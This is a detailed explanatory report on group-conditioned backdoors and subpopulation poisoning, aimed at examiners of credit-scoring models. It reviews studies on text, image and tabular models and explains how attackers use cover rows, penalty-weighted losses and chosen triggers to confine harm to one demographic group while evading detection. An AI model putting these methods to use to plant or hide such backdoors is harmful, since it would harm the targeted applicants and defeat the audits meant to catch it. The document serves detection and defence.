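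An auditor can test a model for this interaction with the H-statistic, but a low value is poor evidence that the model has no rare rule. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, describes the statistic as the share of two columns' joint effect on the output that the sum of their separate effects does not explain. It runs from 0 to 1. With the lender's denial rates, it would be about 0.5 if 1% of applications carried the trigger, but only about 0.1 if one in 10,000 did. If no row in the test data had the trigger, the backdoor would add nothing to the statistic. The overview also warns that there is no established value above which an interaction counts as real.

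### When the model never sees the group

If the lender has removed age from the table, the rule has to rely on proxies, and their errors set a minimum level of spillover. Suppose the best available proxy combines short credit history with little time in the current job, and flags 80% of applicants under 25 but also 10% of older ones. The backdoor denies every flagged applicant who carries the trigger and leaves all other decisions unchanged. If flagged applicants are otherwise typical of their age group, adding the trigger to all 10,000 applications gives the following result.

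| | Under 25 | 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged by the proxy | 1,600 (80%) | 800 (10%) |
| Extra denials | 1,120 (56 points) | 600 (7.5 points) |

A third of the people the rule hits, 800 out of 2,400, are outside the target group. More generally, if the group makes up a share *p* of applicants, and the proxy flags a share *t* of the group and a share *f* of everyone else, the share of hits outside the group is

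(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This share grows as the group gets smaller. With the same proxy, if the group made up 5% of applicants, 70% of the hits would be on other people. A backdoor aimed at a small minority may therefore mostly harm people outside that minority, and an examiner who looks only at the total number of denials could misidentify the target.

The minimum applies to a particular proxy, and a model may use a better proxy than the one the examiner considered. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that classified faces by gender and had no information about race or age beyond the pixels. Its accuracy for people over 60 labelled Latino or Middle Eastern still fell from 100% to 60%. A separate attack aimed at white people aged 30 to 45 reduced accuracy for that group by 15.2 points.

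Removing information about group membership from a model's inputs, rather than only the column that records it, makes it harder to single out a group. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) flipped the cancer labels of one sex in data derived from chest scans. A measure of unfairness between men and women rose close to 1 when the model's inputs revealed the patient's sex, but never exceeded 0.046 when the inputs had been processed to hide it. The harm no longer fell on one sex, but it may not have disappeared, because a model that cannot distinguish men from women may spread the errors over both.

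### Groups defined by a cutoff

Some groups are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as people under 25 or people earning less than 20,000 a year. Errors are likely to occur near the cutoff. Suppose the poisoned rows in the lender's training table cover ages 19 to 24, and the youngest correctly labelled person with the trigger is 31. A decision tree could split them at any age in between. Trees commonly split at the midpoint, here 27.5, so the rule would also apply to everyone aged 25 to 27 with the trigger.

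In a neural network, the effect may fade gradually instead. Take a hidden unit that computes

max(0, 30 × trigger − age)

and adds 0.4 times the result to the log-odds of denial. Without the trigger, the unit has no effect. With it, the unit adds 3.2 for a 22-year-old, 2.0 for a 25-year-old and 0.8 for a 28-year-old, but nothing from age 30. If the older two each began with a 25% chance of denial, their chances would rise to 71% and 43%. Combining more units can make the boundary sharper, but training has little reason to do this without examples close to the line. The lender's hypothetical results by age band, 54 extra points at ages 25 to 29 but only 6 from age 30, would fit either mechanism.

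No study cited here measured this pattern in a credit table. The closest evidence comes from models that locate objects in pictures. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that acted when a person was underneath an umbrella, making the model either label the person a stop sign or fail to detect anyone. They defined "underneath" by comparing the edges of the boxes around the two objects, and changed the labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training pictures. They then filmed people moving umbrellas in and out of the required position. Across two models and both types of attack, the backdoor acted on an average of 0.47% to 3.92% of frames that did not meet the condition. The highest rate in a single video was 10.99%.

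Zhao and colleagues found that both the false activations and the failures in that video occurred very close to the boundary. They did not report how the error rate changed with distance from it, and the position of an umbrella is a different kind of condition from an income. Still, the result is a reason to keep the test bands next to a suspected cutoff narrow. An error that extends 1,000 above an income limit will also affect more people if many customers earn just over that limit.

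### Poisoning a whole subpopulation

Research on subpopulation poisoning, which uses mislabelled rows but no trigger, examines how far an attacker can change a model's behaviour on one group without changing it elsewhere. If the group is a column in the table, even an additive model can represent the harm by raising the group's coefficient. A group-conditioned backdoor is harder to represent because it also requires an interaction between the group and the trigger.

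Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the training data but has a separate sample from the same population. They measured the loss of accuracy inside the poisoned group (target damage) and outside it (collateral damage). One dataset was Adult, US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The results below are averages for the five worst-hit clusters in each test, when the attacker added about as many rows as each cluster already had.

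| Data | Model | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census table) | Small neural network | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Large image network | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | Large image network | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Large language model | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

Damage to the worst-hit Adult cluster reached 66.7 points with only 48 poisoned rows, twice the number of genuine ones. Groups defined by education, race and sex were harder to attack than clusters found automatically, but accuracy for Black women who had finished high school still fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

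Although accuracy fell much further inside the target group, these figures imply about four times as many extra errors outside it, because the groups were small. Adult had 100 clusters, so the average cluster contained 1% of the people. A 34.3-point loss of accuracy in such a cluster adds errors for 0.34% of everyone, while a 1.4-point loss outside it adds errors for about 1.4%. Some of the loss outside the group may be random variation from retraining, since accuracy there rose slightly in one of the other tests. The loss inside the group is probably somewhat inflated too, because the averages cover only the worst-hit clusters.

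Because this kind of attack has no trigger, the harm shows on ordinary inputs. When Xue and colleagues tried one on comments, the accuracy gap between the groups rose from 2.67 to 75.8 points.

### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can reliably resist these attacks. They assume that the population consists of *k* non-overlapping subpopulations and that the algorithm knows which one each person belongs to. The algorithm gives each subpopulation the single label that minimises errors, using only the training rows from that subpopulation. They call such an algorithm locally dependent.

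An attacker can then add at most *n*/*k* rows to any training set of *n* rows and leave the algorithm with a less than 50% chance of returning the same classifier as before. This is because the smallest of the *k* subpopulations contains at most *n*/*k* rows. The attacker copies these rows and reverses the labels on the copies, so the algorithm has equal evidence for both labels and no way to tell which rows are genuine. If one subpopulation is much smaller than the rest, the attack can be smaller too. With 1,000 rows and five subpopulations, one of which makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned rows are enough with a probability of over 99%, compared with 200 under the general bound.

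The theorem's assumptions limit what a lender can conclude from it. Real models do not give everyone in a group the same label, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when poisoned rows outnumbered genuine ones by two to one. The theorem also covers only automatic defences, so a person who checks the labels against a trusted source might still find the attack. It does not cover spillover, because it assumes local dependence, which rules out any effect on other subpopulations. A model that came close to meeting this assumption would be well suited to confining a backdoor to one group.

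Existing defences gave mixed results in tests. On the face data, activation clustering found all the poisoned rows, but it removed 25.7% of the training set and reduced target damage only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

### Why some groups and models are more susceptible

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) asked why some groups are harder to poison than others. They used a linear classifier and attacked 2,736 groups in the Adult data and thousands more in artificial data. For each group, they recorded the smallest number of poisoned rows that made the model misclassify at least half the group, divided by the number of rows in the clean training set.

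Neither the size of the group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted this number well. Rose and colleagues also looked for the model that got the group wrong while fitting the clean data as well as possible, and compared its loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of the clean model. This difference did predict the number well. The group was easy to poison when the difference was small. A large difference meant that getting the group wrong also meant getting many other people wrong, and their correctly labelled rows counteracted the poisoned ones. The same overlap with other people that causes spillover can therefore make an attack harder.

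The amount of poisoning an attack needs is hard to predict from a description of the group. Among women in clerical jobs, the attack needed poisoned rows equal to 7% of the training set for those recorded as "not in family", but only 2% for those recorded as "unmarried". The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to test the effect of model size. They reversed the labels of some of a group's existing rows in three datasets. When they reversed two thirds of the labels, the largest models suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on Adult, 45% more on internet comments and 22% more on celebrity photographs. In a separate test on artificial data, the decision boundary of a logistic regression barely moved, while that of a larger neural network bent around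 the poisoned group. However, a supplier who provides only a small part of a lender's data could not reverse two thirds of a group's labels.

The datasets also differed in how directly they identified the group. For groups that made up about 3% of the training data, damage to the largest model reached 80 points on Adult, which has columns for ethnicity, sex and education, but only about 35 on the comments and 25 on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models can separate a group more easily when a column identifies it. This fits the arithmetic of proxies, but it remains a conjecture because the three datasets differ in many other ways. If it is right, a large model trained on a table that includes the group as a column would be the most exposed.

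Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups tended to suffer more damage, and that the smallest were almost impossible to poison. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that group size does not matter, because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues altered a fixed share of each group's rows, so larger groups received more poisoned rows. Rose and colleagues counted the rows needed to reach a fixed level of damage. Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. On one group of 314 comments, the damage was 2 points for the smallest language model and 82 for a larger one.

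Later work extends these attacks to other settings. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) analyses how added rows can make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, treat groups unequally. *(A)iSpy* (2026) lists subpopulation attacks as a possible goal of malicious code hidden in machine-learning infrastructure. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) warns that methods for improving a model's performance on small groups may conflict with defences against poisoning.

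In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) changed the labels of white men in US census data and trained models to predict income. Predictions for white women, Black men and Black women became less accurate on average, although their rows were unchanged. This happened with both logistic regression and a small neural network. In another test, they damaged predictions for white women by adding only rows of white men.

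For a few groups that do not overlap, the simplest solution is to train a separate model for each, so that poisoned rows in one group cannot affect another, but each model then has less data to learn from. Hu and colleagues instead propose correcting a trained model's average error in every group. This limits how far a group's average prediction can move when its own data have not changed, but it offers little protection against a rare trigger, which barely moves that average.

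## How spillover is held down in published attacks

If the trigger is a loan-purpose code and only young applicants carry it in the training table, most models will learn to deny everyone who carries it. Researchers have used two methods to limit the backdoor to the target group. One is to add cover rows, which show the model applicants outside the group who carry the code and are approved. The other is to change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so that it penalises the model for reacting to the trigger outside the group. An examiner could find traces of cover rows in the lender's training table and of a changed loss in the training code.

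### Cover rows

Suppose an attacker adds the code to 200 rows of young applicants and labels them all "deny", then adds it to 200 rows of older applicants and leaves their labels alone. If a quarter of the older applicants' rows are labeled "deny", the same share as for older applicants generally, then among rows with the code, all 200 young applicants are denied, compared with 50 of the 200 older applicants.

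| | Labelled "deny" | Labelled "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (poisoned rows) | 200 | 0 |
| 25 or over (cover rows) | 50 | 150 |

The rule "deny anyone with the code" gets 150 of these 400 rows wrong. A model can get all 400 right if it denies young applicants with the code and decides on older ones using their other data, so using age in the rule now reduces training error.

Cover rows are hard to spot individually because their labels are correct. Comparing labels with repayment records could expose poisoned rows of borrowers who repaid, but not cover rows. The only false entry in a cover row is the code, which an examiner would have to check against the original application.

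Cover rows also disguise the poisoned ones. Without them, every row with the code is a denial, which an examiner might notice by listing the denial rate for each value in the column. With 200 cover rows the rate is 62.5%, and with 1,000 it would be 37.5%, not far above the lender's ordinary 26%. The difference between the age groups remains visible. Among rows with the code, the denial rate is 100% for young applicants and 25% for older ones, while in the rest of the table the two rates differ by only five percentage points.

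### From source classes to shared features

Cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, come from research on source-class backdoors, which act only on inputs from a chosen class. *Demon in the Variant* tested such backdoors on photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. With 200 poisoned images from one class and no cover images, the model gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class and 54.6% of triggered images overall. Using 2,000 poisoned images from the same class raised the overall rate to 67.1%, and spreading the 2,000 over ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

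This backdoor was somewhat selective even without cover images, unlike the one Xue and colleagues produced by poisoning comments about a single group. One likely reason is that the sign classifier already had to tell the classes apart, whereas a model can learn to spot toxic comments without learning to distinguish religions.

*Demon in the Variant* then kept the poisoned images at 2% of the training set and added cover images. When cover images made up 0.1% of the set, or about 40 images, 12.1% of triggered images from other classes received the target label. With six times as many cover images, the rate fell to 4.8%, and adding more hardly changed it. The success rate inside the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0%, so narrowing the backdoor barely weakened it.

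Other experiments were less successful at confining the backdoor to the source class. *CASSOCK* describes a main limitation of such attacks as the difficulty of combining a high success rate in the source class with a low one elsewhere. The backdoors it used for comparison, which relied on cover images alone, had success rates of 97.2% inside the source class and 5.6% outside it on handwritten digits, 92.8% and 13.7% on everyday objects, and 93.4% and 15.1% on traffic signs. Making the trigger fainter in the poisoned images than in the cover images reduced the outside rates to between 0.7% and 2.3% and slightly raised the inside rates. An examiner should therefore not assume that poisoned and cover rows carry exactly the same trigger.

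A source class is a different condition from a demographic group. Ma and colleagues came closer with a "horizontal class backdoor". Its trigger works only on inputs with an innocuous feature, meaning one that is irrelevant to the model's task and appears in some members of many classes. In a model that recognises celebrities, the trigger might work on any celebrity who is smiling. Ma and colleagues call earlier backdoors "vertical" because those acted on every member of a class.

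"Under 25" is a horizontal condition at the lender, because some young applicants would repay and others would default. The formal definition is the same as for a group-conditioned backdoor, with the feature in place of group membership. The main difference is that age may help predict default, so it is not innocuous in the same sense as a smile.

Ma and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and cover images. In a test on traffic signs where the condition was rain, altering 1% of the training data gave success rates of 72.4% inside the group and 21.5% outside it. Altering 4% raised the rate inside the group to about 92% and lowered the rate outside it to less than 5%, so adding more of both kinds of image made the backdoor stronger and more selective.

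### A loss with a penalty

An attacker who runs the training can put the same preference into the loss. Write ℓ for the error on a single input. Ma and colleagues trained their models to minimise a sum of this form:

*L* = Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* Σ ℓ(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y\**) + *α* Σ ℓ(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y*)

The first sum covers clean inputs and keeps the model accurate on them. The second trains the model to assign the target label *y\** to triggered inputs from the target group, and the third trains it to assign the correct label *y* to triggered inputs from everyone else. The weight *α* sets the penalty on spillover.

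Cover rows impose the same penalty less directly. If *α* and *β* are both 1, the formula is the ordinary loss on a table that contains clean, poisoned and cover rows. Including every cover row twice has the same effect as doubling *α*. A trainer can therefore set the penalty to any value, while a data supplier can adjust it only by changing the number of rows.

The penalty's effect on the two success rates depends on how well the model can identify the group. Suppose the lender has removed age, and the model can identify the group only by the length of an applicant's credit history. There are 400 poisoned rows and 400 cover rows, and every cover row is labelled "approve".

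| Credit history | Poisoned rows (under 25) | Cover rows (25 or over) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 280 | 40 |
| Medium | 80 | 120 |
| Long | 40 | 240 |

The model has to treat all triggered applicants with the same length of history alike. Denying them is optimal when *β* times the number of poisoned rows is greater than *α* times the number of cover rows. The results below assume that *β* is 1 and that future applicants resemble these rows.

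| Penalty *α* | Histories denied | Success rate under 25 | Success rate 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Short and medium | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | Short | 70% | 10% |
| 8 | None | 0% | 0% |

Raising the penalty lowers both the backdoor's success rate inside the target group and its spillover outside the group. The first increase cuts spillover by 60 points and success inside the group by only 10, while the last cuts spillover by 10 points and success by 70. If the table included age, the model could separate the groups perfectly, and in principle any positive penalty would give 100% success inside the group and 0% spillover.

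Ma and colleagues set *α* to 0.3 and *β* to 0.2. When they raised *β*, which shifts the balance the other way, the success rate rose both inside and outside the group. The table compares their results for cover images alone and for the weighted loss. Each pair gives the success rate inside the group, then outside it.

| Pictures | Condition | Cover images only | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Black paper | 99.2% / 0.3% | 99.5% / 0.3% |
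| Traffic signs | Rain | 98.9% / 1.1% | 99.2% / 0.6% |
| Celebrity faces | Glasses | 98.4% / 5.6% | 97.9% / 1.2% |
| Celebrity faces | Open mouth | 93.8% / 8.2% | 98.4% / 2.8% |
| Celebrity faces | Smile | 92.6% / 9.6% | 99.2% / 0.4% |

The weighted loss helped most where cover images alone had been least effective. Ma and colleagues suggest that glasses are easier for a network to learn than a smile because glasses sit in the middle of the face, the region that matters most for recognition.

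For an examiner, the two devices differ mainly in where they leave evidence. A trainer can create the triggered copies during training and discard them afterwards, so the lender's own table may contain no altered rows. The evidence would then be in the training program. Some legitimate fairness methods also add group-dependent terms to the loss, and robustness methods also train on altered inputs. Neither purpose explains a term that writes one fixed value into a column and then sets the label according to the applicant's group.

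### Measurements on text

Xue and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of a group-conditioned backdoor in text classifiers. Their main test used comments on Jewish topics as the target group and "harmless", rather than "toxic", as the target label. They altered 15% of the training data, about 27,000 comments.

| Method | Success rate inside | Success rate outside | Accuracy gap on triggered comments |
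|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the target group only | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| Adding cover rows | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| Adding an optimised trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

Cover rows lowered the attack's success rate by 73 points outside the target group and by 18 points inside it. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop inside the group to cover rows weakening the link between the trigger and the target label. They recovered most of that loss by replacing their handwritten trigger with words found by an automatic search, which favoured words that worked on the target group and left other comments correctly classified.

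The search ran on a stand-in model because the attacker in this scenario cannot see the real one. The results above used a stand-in of the same type as the victim's model. With two other types, the rates were 84.8% inside and 26.9% outside for the first, and 86.6% inside and 23.6% outside for the second. The first has more spillover than the handwritten trigger, so the benefit depends partly on the attacker guessing the right type of model.

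Across three datasets and three language models, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 78.4% to 95.6% inside the target group and from 9.2% to 27.1% outside it. The backdoor was least selective on short sentences where the target group was women, and most selective on news articles about Asia. Xue and colleagues defined the Asia group with a list of keywords such as country names, which probably made it easier for the models to detect.

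Altering more of the data again improved both rates.

| Share of training data altered | Success rate inside | Success rate outside | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.2% | 42.3% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 84.9% | 27.3% | 88.9% |
| 15% | 91.1% | 21.8% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 93.2% | 13.5% | 87.6% |

At 1%, the backdoor still worked on most of its targets but also on two fifths of the other comments. An attacker who can alter only a few rows may therefore have to accept heavy spillover. Lengthening the trigger from one word to five raised the inside rate from 75.6% to 96.5% and lowered the outside rate from 29.2% to 19.9%. A trigger made of sentence structure instead of words, which the search could not optimise, had an inside rate of 79.3% and an outside rate of 32.2%.

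Some of the 21.8% may not be spillover, because Xue and colleagues' formula includes comments that were harmless to begin with. Their appendix does not mention excluding these comments, but their news results suggest that they did exclude such inputs. The news dataset contains equal numbers of articles on four topics, and the target label was "sports". If they had counted real sports articles, about a quarter of the articles outside the target group should have received that label without any spillover, but the reported rates were only 9.2% to 13.6%.

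The accuracy figures must come from a different set of comments than the success rates. With only two labels, a toxic comment that does not receive the target label is correctly classified. If accuracy covered toxic comments alone, it would be 8.9% inside the group and 78.2% outside it, a gap of 69.3 points instead of the reported 45.5. Most likely, the success rates cover only toxic comments and the accuracy figures cover all comments. Some of the 21.8% would then be toxic comments that the model would have missed even without the trigger, so the true spillover is probably smaller.

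The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean comments by 0.9 points. Xue and colleagues compared it with SBPA, a subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues that uses no trigger. In the results table of Xue and colleagues' paper, SBPA reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 71.2%, a loss of 18.1 points, but the loss is given as 16.3 points in the text.

The backdoor slightly worsened ordinary fairness measures. The demographic parity gap on clean comments rose from 14.3 to 18.5 points, and the equal opportunity gap rose from 7.4 to 8.2. An examiner who could compare the model with a trustworthy earlier one might notice the rise in the demographic parity gap, but many legitimate changes to a model could raise it as much.

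### Faces and skin images

The same sequence of steps had already worked on images. In *TrojFair*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained models to sort face photographs into five age bands, with women as the target group and "0–9 years" as the target label. Poisoning only pictures of women gave attack success rates of 99.6% for women and 98.9% for men. Adding cover images reduced these to 90.4% for women and 35.3% for men, and then optimising the trigger gave 97.1% and 22.1%.

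The backdoor was more selective on skin images than on faces. When the target group was patients with dark skin and the target label was "malignant", the outside rates were 12.4% and 14.2% for two types of network. When the group was patients under 20 and the label was one particular skin cancer, the outside rates were 4.3% and 3.6%, but the inside rate was also lower, at about 89%. The group, the number of labels and other features of the data all differed from the test on faces, so it is hard to tell what explains the low spillover.

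Zheng and colleagues also tested the face trigger on three networks other than the one it was tuned to. It still worked on about 94% of women, but the share of men it worked on rose to between 29% and 31%. As with the comments, a mismatch between the attacker's model and the victim's mainly increased spillover.

*Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) studies an attack on federated learning, in which several parties train copies of a model on their own data and combine the updates into one shared model. The paper reports that the attack increased the demographic parity gap by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. This figure describes the difference between groups, so it does not show how many people outside the target group the attack affected.

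Zheng and colleagues point out that Furth and colleagues assumed an attacker who can reach the victim's local model and replace the shared one. Most lenders would not face such an attacker, though one that trains a model jointly with other banks would. Zheng and colleagues add that the attack had a limited effect on image recognition when the group was defined by age. They attribute this to the lack of cover images, which fits their own results.

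### Selectivity and persistence

Luo and Shu wanted their backdoor to survive further training by the customer. They gave the three parts of the loss equal weight and added terms that act on the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an input before answering. One term penalises any change the trigger causes in the representation of inputs from outside the target group. Another pushes the representation of triggered inputs from the target group away from its normal position.

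They did not report a success rate outside the group, but their accuracy figures allow a comparison with the two earlier methods, which they adapted to the same model. The table shows results on skin lesion pictures, with women as the target group. The first two columns, calculated by subtraction, show how much accuracy the model lost to the trigger when the attacker released it.

| Method | Loss for women | Loss for men | Accuracy gap after two rounds of further training |
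|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 72.6 points | 15.1 points | 27.6 to 33.0 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 72.0 points | None (gain of 1.6) | 8.8 to 10.1 points |
| Xue and colleagues | 69.1 points | 5.1 points | 5.9 to 7.3 points |

All three backdoors harmed women about equally at first. The most persistent one also harmed men the most, which suggests that greater persistence makes a backdoor somewhat less selective, though one dataset is not enough to establish this. Luo and Shu's method was less selective on chest X-rays, where men were the target group, than on skin pictures. The trigger reduced accuracy on the X-rays by 31.3 points for men and 13.9 for women, so women lost over two fifths as much accuracy as men.

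Further training on the skin pictures weakened the backdoor but made it more selective. After two rounds, the trigger reduced accuracy by 31 to 35 points for women and by 0.8 to 2.3 points for men. Each round used pictures of different parts of the body, so some of the change may be due to easier pictures. Still, a lender that retrains a purchased model could reduce the spillover that might reveal a backdoor while leaving much of the harm to the target group.

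Adding examples from earlier rounds to the customer's training, known as rehearsal, did not help, and the final gap was 71.3 points. Luo and Shu compare this with 58 to 69 points for the other training methods, but their main results list 27.6 to 33.0 points for those methods, so it is uncertain how much larger the gap was with rehearsal.

### Selective effects without a planted backdoor

A trigger can also affect one group more than another in a model that nobody has tampered with. Cerreta and Costa searched for such a trigger in experiments with a filter for sexual images, and found a pattern of changes to brightness, colour and shape. In the best of three runs on faces labelled Black or white, the filter flagged 84% of the altered pictures of one group as unsafe (211 of 250) and 12% of those of the other (31 of 250). In the other two runs, it flagged 63% and 18%, and 78% and 10%.

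These rates are about as far apart as those of some planted backdoors. The method worked less well for age and gender, where the filter's answers correctly identified the person's group only 64% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search also needed about ten million queries, which a lender would probably notice if they came through its application system.

Cerreta and Costa searched for changes that separated the groups, so their results are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary change would do so. But an examiner who searches a model for suspicious triggers does something similar. A search over enough combinations of values may find one that affects young applicants far more than older ones, even in an honestly trained model.

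### How far spillover has fallen, and at what cost

The table lists results for planted backdoors aimed at demographic groups or at text about a group. Each range covers the models tested on that dataset. None of the rates has the base rate subtracted.

| Study | Data | Target group | Success rate inside | Success rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Online comments | Jewish topics | 91.1–95.6% | 19.7–22.0% |
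| Xue and colleagues | Short sentences | Women | 78.4–84.1% | 24.3–27.1% |
| Xue and colleagues | News articles | Asia | 94.7–95.5% | 9.2–13.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Faces | Women | 97.1–97.6% | 13.5–22.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Skin images | Dark skin | 92.5–93.6% | 12.4–14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Skin images | Patients under 20 | 88.8–88.9% | 3.6–4.3% |

In most of these tests, the trigger still worked on between a tenth and a quarter of the people or texts it should not have affected. Ma and colleagues kept that rate below 3% in all five of their tests only when the attacker controlled the training. Their backdoors depended on features such as rain or a smile, and nobody has shown that the same training loss would work as well for age or ethnicity.

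The main drawback for the attacker is the number of rows that must be altered. The attacks in the table altered about 15% of the training data. In a dataset of 100,000 past loans, that would mean 15,000 rows with a code that almost no genuine application contains, and a simple count of the values in the column would reveal it. The traffic-sign experiments needed only 2% to 4%, so a smaller attack on a lender may be possible, especially if the group is easy to recognise. The loss of clean accuracy is a minor drawback, at most 2.6 points in the tests listed here and usually about one.

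None of these studies used a credit table, so spillover in a credit model could be lower or higher than they report. An age column would make the group much easier to recognise than it is in a photograph or a comment, but the group may be harder to recognise if the lender has removed that column.

Lower spillover also makes a backdoor harder to find by testing people outside its target group. If a backdoor aimed at young applicants also makes the model reject 22% of the older applicants it would otherwise approve, an examiner who tries the trigger on 13 older applicants the model normally approves has a 96% chance of seeing at least one rejection. With 1% spillover, the chance falls to 12%, so a test sample with few young applicants could easily miss the backdoor.

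## What can serve as a trigger in a credit table

A trigger in a loan application usually overwrites genuine information, because the application has a fixed set of columns and the model may need the value in any of them. For example, when an attacker enters the lender's rare loan-purpose code as a trigger, it replaces the real purpose of the loan. In a photograph, by contrast, an attacker can add a small patch in one corner without covering the face, and in a sentence they can add an extra word almost anywhere.

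*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* lists several other differences between tables and images. Each column has its own type and range, while all pixels share the same scale. A categorical column can hold only one of its permitted codes. Column order has no meaning, so a table has no equivalent of an image's corner. A single column can also dominate the prediction. In an untampered model trained on loan data, setting the risk grade to one particular value gave more than 90% of test rows the same label. Such a large effect from a small change would suggest a backdoor in an image classifier, but it may be normal in a credit model.

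Columns also constrain one another. A 22-year-old cannot have spent 15 years in the current job, and a monthly instalment must match the loan's amount, interest rate and duration. A trigger can break such a rule even if each of its values is normal for its column, and only a check that compares columns will detect the violation.

The lender's own data preparation can rule out some triggers. Many scorecards sort amounts into bands before scoring them. If all loans from 5,000 to 7,500 fall into one band, the model cannot tell 5,000 from 5,013, so a trigger in the last digits, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues imagine, would have no effect. Merging rare loan-purpose codes into "other" would also disable a trigger that uses one of those codes. Lenders that use boosted trees may skip both steps, because trees can work with the raw values.

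### Who controls each column

German Credit is a public table of 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 columns and a label for good or bad risk. It has been in a University of California, Irvine repository since 1994, according to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022). The dataset does not record who supplied each value, so the sources listed in the table below are based on ordinary lending practice.

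| Who controls the value | Columns | What would expose a strange value |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant chooses it | Amount, duration, purpose | Little, if it is within the lender's limits |
| The applicant states it and the lender seldom checks | Telephone, years at address, number of dependants | Little, but these columns allow only two to four values |
| The applicant states it and documents can confirm it | Age, marital status and sex, foreign worker, job, time in job, housing, property, guarantors | A comparison with the documents |
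| The lender's own records | Current account, savings, number of loans at this bank | A comparison with the account system |
| Records of this and other lenders | Credit history, other instalment plans | A fresh credit report |
| The lender's software calculates it | Instalment as a share of income | Repeating the calculation |

An applicant who has paid for an approval needs a trigger they can enter themselves. The easiest columns to use are amount, duration and purpose, because there is no document to check them against. A trigger meant to harm applicants is more likely to be in a column that staff, a broker's software or a credit bureau fills in. If an examiner suspects a particular person, the columns that person can change are a good place to start.

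Only amount, duration and age can take more than eleven different values, so most columns leave little room for an unusual value that could act as a trigger. However, the list of loan purposes includes "vacation", which none of the 1,000 applicants gave, and "retraining", which nine gave. An application form would accept either code, although the model was trained on almost no examples of them.

Odd values also occur without an attacker. In Give Me Some Credit, a public table of 150,000 borrowers, a few hundred rows show 96 or 98 late payments in each of three columns. These values are almost certainly codes for special circumstances rather than real counts, and more than half of these borrowers fell into serious arrears. Even without tampering, a model trained on this table can learn to deny anyone with a 98.

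A trigger can instead combine values that are individually common. German Credit has 20 columns, so each applicant has 1,140 three-column combinations of values. Many of these will be unique in such a small table, so a combination's rarity is weak evidence that somebody planted it.

Some triggers mainly affect one group even if the model ignores group membership. Suppose the lender's form has a code for student loans, which 2% of young applicants and 0.1% of older ones use. An ordinary backdoor denies everyone with this code. If these applicants are otherwise typical, the backdoor wrongly denies 28 of the 2,000 young applicants and 6 of the 8,000 older ones, so more than four fifths of those wrongly denied are young. Adding the code to everyone's application would show that the backdoor works on both groups, so the examiner should also count how many applicants in each group actually have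 the code.

### Attacks on transformers and boosted trees

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* tested three transformers, which are neural networks that weigh the columns of a row against one another, as well as XGBoost and another kind of neural network. Its Loan dataset has about 589,000 rows and 68 columns. The other datasets contain forest cover, particle physics, astronomical or artificial data. The study compared three kinds of poisoned row.

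| Variant | Change to the poisoned rows | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | One to three columns receive a value above the genuine maximum, and the label changes | About 100% in nearly every test on transformers when 3% of rows were altered, often with far fewer |
| In range | Three columns each receive their most common value, and the label changes | About 100% in most tests, with up to 3% of rows altered |
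| Correctly labelled | One column receives an out-of-range value, only in rows that already have the target label | Over 90% in most tests |

The out-of-range trigger works well but is easy to detect, since a list of each column's largest values would reveal it. The in-range trigger would pass that check because each of its three values is the most common one in its column. Only the combination is unusual, and no clean row in the study contained it.

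A data supplier who cannot change the lender's repayment labels could still use the correctly labelled variant by adding an unusual value to the rows of borrowers who defaulted. Comparing labels with repayment records would not expose this. On the Loan data, this variant needed about twice as many altered rows as the variant with changed labels.

XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the transformers. Most attacks on it reached a 100% success rate with very few poisoned rows, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Results varied more for DeepFM, the other kind of neural network. With an in-range trigger in 3% of the Loan rows, five runs of the same experiment gave success rates from 81% to 99%.

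These are raw success rates, and at least one of them is misleading. On the particle-physics data, the in-range values already caused a clean model to predict the target label in most cases, so a success rate near 100% is little evidence that the backdoor works. Only a comparison with a clean model can separate the backdoor's effect from that of the values themselves.

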